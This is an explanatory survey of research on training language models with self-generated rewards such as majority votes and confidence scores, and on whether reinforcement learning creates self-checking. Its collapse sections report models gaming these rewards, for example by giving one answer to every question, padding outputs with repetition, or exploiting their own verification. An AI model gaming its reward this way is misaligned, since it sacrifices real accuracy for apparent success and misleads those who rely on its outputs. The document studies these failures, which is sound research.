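When a model reviews its own answer, it uses its judgement once, on one question. Training can instead use the model's own outputs as a reward, so that the effect is stored in the weights. This intrinsic reward needs no answer key, and in many experiments it raised scores about as fast as rewards based on known answers. With longer training on large sets of questions, accuracy usually fell again, sometimes to zero.

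### Replacing the verifier in GRPO

GRPO needs only one number per rollout, so a training program can replace the verifier's score without changing the rest of the algorithm. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), that number is 1 if the rollout's answer matches the majority vote and 0 otherwise. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. For each benchmark, they trained a model on the questions without the answers, then tested it on the same questions.

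| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. The gains in mathematics are large, and training on one benchmark also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, so the method can help a model that already reasons at length. GPQA's science questions have four options, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B started only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing. Many of its majority answers were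 probably wrong, which would explain why voting did not help.

Intuitor rewards confidence instead of agreement. Its measure, self-certainty, is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{i,<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{|y_i|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})\big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the rollout in tokens, $V$ is the vocabulary, $|V|$ is its size, and $U$ gives every token in it the same probability. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a position where all four are equally likely scores 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. The score depends on neither the token the model goes on to pick nor the correctness of the final answer. GRPO then compares $u_i$ with the group's average, as it would any other reward.

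Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems with three rewards in turn. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and CRUXEval-O tests whether a model can predict the output of a short program.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
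| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Zhao and colleagues describe Intuitor as matching training on known answers in mathematics, though it scored two to three points lower. More surprisingly, mathematical training with self-certainty improved programming. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same base model in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* and found that self-certainty had a smaller advantage on LiveCodeBench. Training on known answers raised the score from 9.6% to 12.3%, and self-certainty raised it to 14.9%. In their run, Intuitor also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 36.9% to 24.5%, a drop that Zhao and colleagues had not seen.

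Some of these gains probably come from better-formed output rather than better reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.0% on LiveCodeBench and 43.1% on GSM8K in Wen and colleagues' tests, well below the smaller 3B model's 9.6% and 67.9%. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at the tasks themselves. Zhao and colleagues report that their 1.5B model at first produced repetitive text, and any training that stops this will raise its scores.

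### The sharpening theorem

Sharpening means moving probability towards answers the model already favours. He et al. prove that, under certain assumptions, majority-vote training sharpens the model until a single answer has all the probability.

The proof starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let $\pi_k$ be the model at the start of round $k$. If the reward stays fixed and training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_k$, the best possible new model is

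$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The majority reward is either 1 or 0, so every output that ends in the majority answer gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before this rescaling. If the majority answer has a total probability $p_k$, the optimum gives it

$$p^*_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p_k)}$$

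A real update covers only a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance from $p_k$ to $p^*_{k+1}$. The theorem then makes two assumptions:

- **A stable majority.** The most common answer to the question is the same in every round.
- **Real progress.** Each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance, so $\eta_k \ge \eta_{\min} > 0$.

Under these assumptions, $p_k$ rises to 1. The outputs that end in the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, while the total probability of all other outputs, $1 - p_k$, falls to 0. Eventually, each round multiplies $1 - p_k$ by at most $1 - \eta_{\min}(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$. If every update reaches its optimum, this factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$.

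The main text of He et al. states a weaker version of the progress assumption, requiring only that $p_k$ increase in every round. That is not enough, because a share that goes from 40% to 41%, 41.5% and 41.75% can rise forever without passing 42%. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger version.

The theorem also depends on comparing each new model with the previous round's model. If the reference model were fixed and the majority stable, every round would have the same optimum, and training would stop there. This makes little practical difference when the penalty is as weak as those in common use. At $\beta = 0.005$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$, so even one step to the optimum would give the majority answer practically all the probability.

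To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 rollouts in each vote. The most common answer never changed in 50 steps, and its share of the vote rose from 7–15% to 98–100%. Their other experiments used eight rollouts, which makes the vote far less stable.

He et al. write that all intrinsic rewards lead to sharpening, but their theorem covers only majority voting. They sketch a proof for rewards that rise with an output's probability. That sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, because a less probable output can have higher self-certainty, and they acknowledge that Intuitor needs a separate analysis.

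### A wrong majority worked by hand

Suppose that a wrong answer to a question has 40% of the probability, the right answer has 30%, and various other wrong answers share the rest. Let $\beta = 1$, so that the factor is $e \approx 2.718$, and let every round reach its optimum. After one round of majority-vote training, the wrong answer has

$$\frac{0.4 \times 2.718}{0.4 \times 2.718 + 0.6} \approx 0.64$$

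and the right one has $0.3 / 1.687 \approx 0.18$. With a verifier, the factor goes to the right answer instead.

| Round | Majority vote: wrong answer | Majority vote: right answer | Verifier: wrong answer | Verifier: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 26% | 54% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 14% | 76% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 6% | 90% |

The model, the penalty and the size of the updates are the same in both cases. If the right answer had started with 40% and the wrong one with 30%, the two rewards would have produced identical training. Training on a majority vote can therefore match training on an answer key for a while, because both give the same rewards on every question where the majority is right.

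Some rewards are correct even when the majority vote is wrong. At the start of the example, the 30% of rollouts with wrong answers that lost the vote correctly receive 0, but those with the right answer wrongly receive 0 and those with the wrong answer that won wrongly receive 1. He and colleagues call the share of correctly assigned rewards the reward accuracy. In this example, it falls from 30% to about 3% by the third round.

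The example assumes enough rollouts that the most probable answer wins every vote. With only eight rollouts, the right answer would get more votes than the popular wrong one about 29% of the time, and training would then reinforce the right answer.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. They compared rewards based on the majority vote with rewards based on the true answers, and tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in training, the majority reward produced scores equal to or slightly higher than those from the true answers on all three tests. Later, the majority reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell.

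The team then tested five intrinsic rewards while varying the temperature, the KL penalty, the number of rollouts and the number of examples per update. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the choices mostly affected how soon it came. Adding a KL penalty to majority voting delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

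Training collapsed sooner with more votes per question. Runs with 32 rollouts per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed the first pass without collapsing. A larger vote more reliably identifies the answer the model gives most often, but if that answer is wrong, the larger vote only reinforces it more consistently.

The five rewards failed in three ways:

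- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy slowly and did not collapse within one pass.
- **Very short outputs.** One reward was the probability of the whole output, which is a product over its tokens. At 90% per token, ten tokens have a probability of 35% and a hundred have 0.003%, so the model learned to give brief answers.
- **Repetition.** Two rewards averaged a measure of certainty over the tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, and padding an output with it raises the average.

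The team trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using the average log-probability of the output's tokens as the reward. After 100 passes, the model's most probable answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original answer.

### Why results can exceed the original vote

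If training did nothing but sharpen each question separately, a model's final accuracy could not exceed the accuracy of its original majority vote. TTRL did exceed it. He and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and the majority was right on 50.8% of the questions. After TTRL, a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. (They name the test as AIME 2024, but the trained scores match Zuo and colleagues' AMC results.)

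The theorem treats questions as independent, but a model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one question changes its answers to others, including the votes that produce later rewards. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, on which its most confident output was usually wrong. Each time, the model's answers to the same two other problems went from wrong to right. In the previous experiment, those two were also the only problems that the model came to answer correctly after training on them directly. The result shows that training on one problem can correct answers to others, but the problems used to test this were unusually likely to show the effect.

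Another experiment trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the base model's majority answer was wrong. Almost none of the votes during training matched the true answer, and after 100 steps none did. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. He and colleagues attribute this to sharpening on the test questions, where confidence matched correctness more closely. The training may also have taught general habits, such as giving the answer in the expected format. Some models improve even when trained on random rewards, so a gain on new questions is weak evidence that the votes contained useful information.

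### Collapse to one answer for every question

The theorem does not fully explain the collapse either. If every question settled on its original majority answer, accuracy would end up at the level of the original vote, which is well above zero for these models. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward and 32 rollouts per question. When the model trained on MATH problems and on AIME problems from before 2024, its best scores on new tests essentially matched those from training with true answers. When it trained on DAPO, it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final performance with true answers, and then deteriorated sharply. After the collapse, it produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, rather than each question's original majority answer.

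This strategy earns the highest possible reward, because rollouts that all give the same answer always agree with the majority. It also breaks the theorem's assumption of a stable majority, since the majority answer to most questions has to change during training. Training can therefore damage a model in two ways. The model can become more confident in its original mistakes, or its answers can stop depending on the questions, and only the second can reduce accuracy to zero.

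One of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies helps to separate the two. They used majority votes from the untrained model as fixed labels throughout training. Many labels were still wrong, but training became much more stable and reached about the same performance as with the changing vote. With fixed labels, giving one answer to every question no longer earns full reward. Another remedy was to train on the third of DAPO problems that were easiest for the model, which prevented the collapse over three passes. Choosing problems by the size of the majority worked and requires no known answers. A third remedy was to stop training at peak performance, which they detected using the true answers to 1% of the problems. This small amount of outside feedback determines which version of the model is kept.

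### Why small sets of questions are safer

He et al. trained a model on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but consistently began to exploit the reward with 512 or more. The results for the 32-problem and 512-problem sets were the same in three repetitions with different random seeds.

They suggest that a small set leads to local memorisation and mostly preserves the model's general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A factor of two is modest evidence for such a sharp difference in outcome. Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, based on training a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The model soon gave the same answer in every rollout for a question, which made every advantage zero, so learning stopped before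 the model found the shortcut. With a large set, there are still questions on which the rollouts disagree.

Both accounts fit TTRL's stability on small benchmarks. When He and colleagues trained on 40 AMC problems, scores rose on those problems and on AIME 2024 and then levelled off. Test-time training on an intrinsic reward is therefore a reasonable way to adapt a model to a small batch of unanswered questions, but the small batch also limits what the model can learn. The fair baseline is a majority vote by the model before this training. Shafayat and colleagues found that a vote after test-time training was somewhat more accurate, and they describe the gain as relatively limited.

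### How far results from small models reach

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Zuo and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, but only in the short test-time setting. DeepSeek-R1, by comparison, has 671 billion.

The algebra of sharpening does not depend on model size, and a model of any size would earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Size could affect how soon a model reaches that point. A stronger model has fewer wrong majorities to amplify, and TTRL's gains generally grew with size. But in He and colleagues' longer runs, the larger model collapsed first in both pairs they compared. The model with 4 billion weights collapsed before the one with 1.7 billion in one family, and the model with 8 billion collapsed about 40 steps before the one with 3 billion in another. Two pairs are too few to project a trend to models a hundred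 times larger.

Earlier training mattered at least as much as size. With a majority-vote reward, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to near-zero reward accuracy by step 200, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's outputs stayed above 80% throughout. He et al. propose testing base models by how long they take to collapse. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from training with true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no known answers, but they define collapse as reward accuracy below 1%, which they can only measure by comparing the rewards with the true answers.

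### Confidence rewards for code

Voting is hard to apply to programs, because two correct programs can look very different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested four confidence rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model, which had already learned from R1's outputs, on 6,753 programming problems. For comparison, they ran GRPO with real test cases.

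A model trained on one confidence reward scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached after 100. Scores under all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the model trained on self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. The models learned to be confident by reasoning only briefly, and their outputs shrank over the first 100 steps from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO.

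Shorter outputs may also explain some of the early gain. The model typically wrote 7,300 tokens and the limit was 8,192, so it must often have hit the limit, and slightly shorter reasoning would let it finish. At step 80, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, GRPO scored 17.9% and the best confidence reward scored 14.7%.

These results differ from Zhao and colleagues' improvement in programming, but the two studies also started with different kinds of models. Intuitor improved base models whose outputs were often badly formed, while Jin and colleagues started with a model that already reasoned at length, so its performance had more room to decline. They also tested confidence training as a first stage by switching to GRPO at several points in the self-certainty run. This gave no significant benefit over using GRPO from the start. They recommend obtaining verifiable rewards where possible and otherwise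 using confidence rewards only early in training.

### Using internal feedback selectively

Newer methods try to discard the least reliable internal feedback. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) makes smaller updates on questions where a different sample of rollouts could have changed the vote. Its method matched or beat the strongest TTRL variant in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The smaller updates reduce errors from chance, but they don't help where the model favours a wrong answer, because the vote is then stable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses such cases by checking the votes with a tool, which reintroduces outside feedback.

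In October 2026, Lu, Yang and colleagues presented SIF, a more selective form of Intuitor, in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. They had found that Intuitor's average hides large differences in certainty between tokens. SIF sorts each rollout's tokens from most to least certain and takes averages at ten places along the ranking. One rollout beats another only if it is more certain at eight or more of these places, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other rollouts for the same question. SIF ignores very short rollouts and skips groups whose rewards are all equal.

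The table gives average accuracy on 12 benchmarks in mathematics and science after training on MATH. SIF's figures come from the end of training, while the other trained models' figures come from a checkpoint chosen for its accuracy on validation questions, which gives them an advantage. VIGOR, Wen and colleagues' method, rewards outputs whose log-probability is least sensitive to small changes in the weights, after a correction for length.

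| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Intuitor | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| VIGOR | 21.6% | 34.9% | 41.9% |
| Majority vote | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| SIF | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| Known answers | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

SIF did better than Intuitor on all three models. It also did better than training on known answers on the two Qwen models, but on the Llama model, known answers and the plain majority vote both did better than SIF. A reward computed without the answers should not be more accurate than one based on them, so the Qwen runs with known answers probably used them poorly. SIF's filtering may suit GRPO, which learns nothing from groups with equal rewards.

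SIF's clearer benefit is stability. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with Intuitor, its self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy fell similarly when some of Intuitor's rollouts were discarded at random, so SIF's choice of rollouts matters. But SIF's accuracy on its training questions also slipped late in training, from 75.2% to 71.1%. Longer runs would be needed to show whether SIF has stopped the decline or only slowed it.

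Lu and colleagues describe an Intuitor model that, late in training, had to list the divisors of 284. It computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142, then checked its list repeatedly, leaving out 142 each time. Its average self-certainty on this problem was higher than at an earlier, more accurate stage of training. A reward for confidence can evidently strengthen the habit of re-checking without improving the checks.

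### A model that checks its own sums

He and colleagues argue that rewards from outside the model are the better route to large-scale training, and support this with a test on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with varying targets. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The model proposed an expression, then received a second prompt with instructions for checking it and answered "True" or "False". They used this verdict as the reward.

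Both models reached higher accuracy than they did with a confidence reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of puzzles solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% and finished above 80%.

Judged by where the verdict comes from, the reward in the Countdown test is intrinsic, although He and colleagues class it as external. The same weights wrote the answer and the verdict, and no calculator or other program decided the reward. He and colleagues argue for external rewards because a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable as the model changes. In the Countdown test, the reliability of the verdict changed during training and also depended on the wording of the checking prompt. The smaller base model learned with one prompt and failed with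 another, whereas a calculator would have given the same result both times. The checking prompt states the rules of the puzzle but doesn't indicate whether a particular expression is right.

Classified this way, the result suggests that intrinsic rewards need not all fail alike. A vote or a confidence score measures how strongly the model favours an answer. Working through the sum again is a separate computation that can reject the favoured answer. This check uses the generation-verification gap in training, and it should help wherever the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

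The recovery in reward accuracy does not by itself show that the model became better at checking its answers. A model that approved everything would have a reward accuracy equal to the share of puzzles it solved, so the figure can rise because the answers improve, even if the checking stays the same or gets worse. Separate error rates for right and wrong expressions would show whether the checking improved. A further run using a calculator's verdict instead of the model's, on the same puzzles and for several times as many steps, would show how much performance is lost by relying on the self-check and whether the self-check eventually collapses too.

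## Whether reinforcement learning creates reflection or brings it out

As R1-Zero's training went on, its accuracy rose and words such as "wait" became more common in its reasoning. A natural reading is that reinforcement learning taught the model to check its work, and that the checking made it more accurate. This reading combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Reflective text becomes more common during reinforcement learning.
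- Reinforcement learning creates the habit, rather than strengthening one the model already had.
- The reflection is what makes the answers more accurate.

DeepSeek's word counts support only the claim about frequency. Testing the other claims requires experiments on models before reinforcement learning and experiments that add or remove reflection.

### Reflection in base models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 problems from the MATH dataset to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and to several other base models. To detect reflection in the answers, they combined a program that searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" with a reading by GPT-4o-mini, because each method produced false alarms. Their phrase list leaves out "wait", which they found often appears without any real re-examination, although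 *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats it as a common sign of reconsideration.

V3-Base already reflected fairly often. One of its answers, about Pascal's triangle, includes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often on the same problems, so reinforcement learning appears to have strengthened a behavior the base model already had. The base model may have learned some of this behavior from the OpenAI models' answers in its training text.

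R1-Zero's longer outputs are also weak evidence of better reflection. The form of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyse divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong rollouts, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, both have an advantage of −0.58. Each token in the longer rollout gets a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer.

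This bias probably explains only part of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length. The formula DeepSeek published for R1 does not divide by length. The bias also favours short right answers, but right answers grew about eightfold, from 621 characters in V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero, as much as wrong answers did.

### Habits that let a model improve

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing habits, a model that lacks them should improve less. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, where they trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way for 250 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen, which already had the habits, finished at about 60%, while Llama, which lacked them, finished at about 30%.

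Before training, Qwen's outputs showed four habits more often than Llama's: checking results, abandoning a failed approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen's checking and backtracking increased as its accuracy rose, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

Other differences between the two models could explain this result. To test whether the habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that showed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length, left its accuracy at about 30% to 35%, so longer outputs alone did not explain the improvement. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

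The same approach worked with more general text. The team rewrote mathematical web pages into 8.3 million tokens of questions with worked solutions that often used the four habits, and trained Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Llama again reached about Qwen's level, while a control set that rarely used the habits brought little improvement.

These interventions are good evidence that a model's early habits affect how much it gains from a verifier. They also show that developers can supply those habits through imitation. But they cover only two small models and one puzzle, Countdown, which particularly rewards trying a combination, rejecting it and trying another. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and just moved on to the next one. A count of reflective phrases would miss that the model was still searching and rejecting candidates.

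### Repairing planted errors

A model can write "let me check" without finding a mistake. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' solutions to test whether the models could find them. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model changed something in it, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. Nothing indicated that there was an error. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with and without the change.

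| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, error planted | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, error planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

The larger ordinary models recovered in more than 40% of cases, which supports the view that reinforcement learning amplifies an existing ability. R1, a reasoning model, recovered almost every time, so the amplification can be large. But the recovery rate of QwQ, another reasoning model, fell to 24.0% on GSM8K when it had to continue reasoning that another model had started. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training tied the ability to its own writing style.

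R1 is also much larger than the other models, and the team could not test DeepSeek-V3 for comparison. The planted errors may be unusually easy to notice, because the models would probably not have made them.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates a model's ability to fix an error from its tendency to do so. The benchmark places the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy is lower when the error is the model's own:

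$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 36.3% of the time when an error is in its own response and 55.6% of the time when the error is in a user's message, its blind spot is the relative drop between the two rates, or about 35%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, so these models could fix many errors in a user's message that they left alone in their own output.

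Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The next table compares its effect with that of reasoning training, using accuracy across three sets of problems with planted errors.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning counterpart | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
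| phi-4 | phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

For most of these pairs, one word had about as much effect as the training. The Qwen3 rows are especially informative because each compares the same weights with thinking mode on and off. Those weights had been trained with reinforcement learning, yet the blind spot remained when the prompt turned thinking mode off. The training evidently made re-checking likely in one format but not in every format.

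Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that models imitate. In several common fine-tuning sets, the typical response contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while responses in two large sets written by reasoning models typically contain 30 to 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. A model can therefore learn to reflect without reinforcement learning of its own, although the examples came from reasoning models.

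"Wait" is a fairer prompt than "find problems with your answer", but it still hints at an error, and every response in this benchmark contains one. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The 64.5% figure was also measured on planted errors. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, the experiment can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

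### How often second thoughts change the answer

Even if reinforcement learning strengthens reflection, the gain in accuracy might come from something else. Liu and colleagues collected 100 of R1-Zero's answers to each question and compared those that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection may still have helped, because a model is more likely to write "let me re-examine this" when an attempt is going badly.

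In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models, including a later version of R1, on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked each place where an output reached a possible final answer, and a program checked whether that answer was right. The team counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection might have helped more.

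The 2% share is larger than it sounds, because most first answers were already right and could not improve. In another experiment, the team stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a first answer. Its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and its outputs became 29.9% shorter. The lost reflections would have made up for about a fifth of the 19.1% of answers that were wrong at that point. This estimate is rough, because detector errors may have caused some of the drop.

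Kang and colleagues then measured two models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Gain in first-answer accuracy | Gain from later reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

Almost all of the improvement came from better first answers. But both models had already learned from R1's outputs, so they reflected at length before this training began. The result therefore does not show how R1-Zero, which started from a base model, improved.

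Training by imitation had a similar effect. The team fine-tuned two other models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Training on the longer solutions raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points more than training on the shorter ones, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Raising the share of training examples in which reflection fixed a mistake from 0% to 100% made no clear difference to accuracy or to how often the models fixed their own mistakes.

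Kang and colleagues count as reflection only what a model writes after its first answer. If a model tries a substitution, notices a contradiction and starts again before reaching an answer, all of that counts as the first try. Backtracking on Countdown works this way, and so may most of the useful checking in mathematics. The study gives strong evidence that returning to a finished answer contributes little to these models' accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much corrections made before that answer contribute. The priming experiments with Llama suggest that those corrections can matter a great deal.

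### Base models that catch up over many attempts

The dispute about reflection is part of a wider one about whether reinforcement learning gives a model any ability that its base model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models try each problem many times. They compared models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and other families before and after training with verifiable rewards, using problems in mathematics and programming and questions about images.

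The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A made-up example with two problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls.

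| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is about eight times as accurate on one attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100% or of zero, and fewer had a low but nonzero rate.

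This suggests that reinforcement learning selects among methods the base model already has, because a model that can solve a problem in 256 attempts only needs to use the successful method more often. On AIME 2024, the trained model also solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't. The base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although that test used only two problems. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that a stronger teacher can supply methods the base model lacked.

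Some correct answers among 256 attempts at a numerical problem could be lucky guesses, so the team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 problems had at least one valid solution. The same crossover appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

### Why the range of solvable problems can shrink

An accurate verifier does not in itself reduce the number of problems a model can solve. The previous section's formula for the best possible update makes right answers more probable on every question that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so pass@k should rise for every $k$. But Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell during training while pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Something the formula leaves out must have caused the drop in pass@256.

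Two likely causes are small rollout groups and shared weights. GRPO seldom reinforces a rare solution because most groups don't contain it. Meanwhile, updates for other questions change the same weights and can make that solution even rarer. In the team's tests, increasing the group size from 8 to 32 rollouts raised pass@k slightly, as expected if small groups are part of the cause. The base model still eventually scored higher.

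The crossover also matters less in practice than it may seem to. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can pick out the right attempt, which requires a verifier. Whether the ability counts as "already there" also depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include a correct solution in astronomically many attempts. Their claim is therefore about what a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts. Within that limit, raising a success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 can make an unusable ability usable.

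### When training extends what a model can solve

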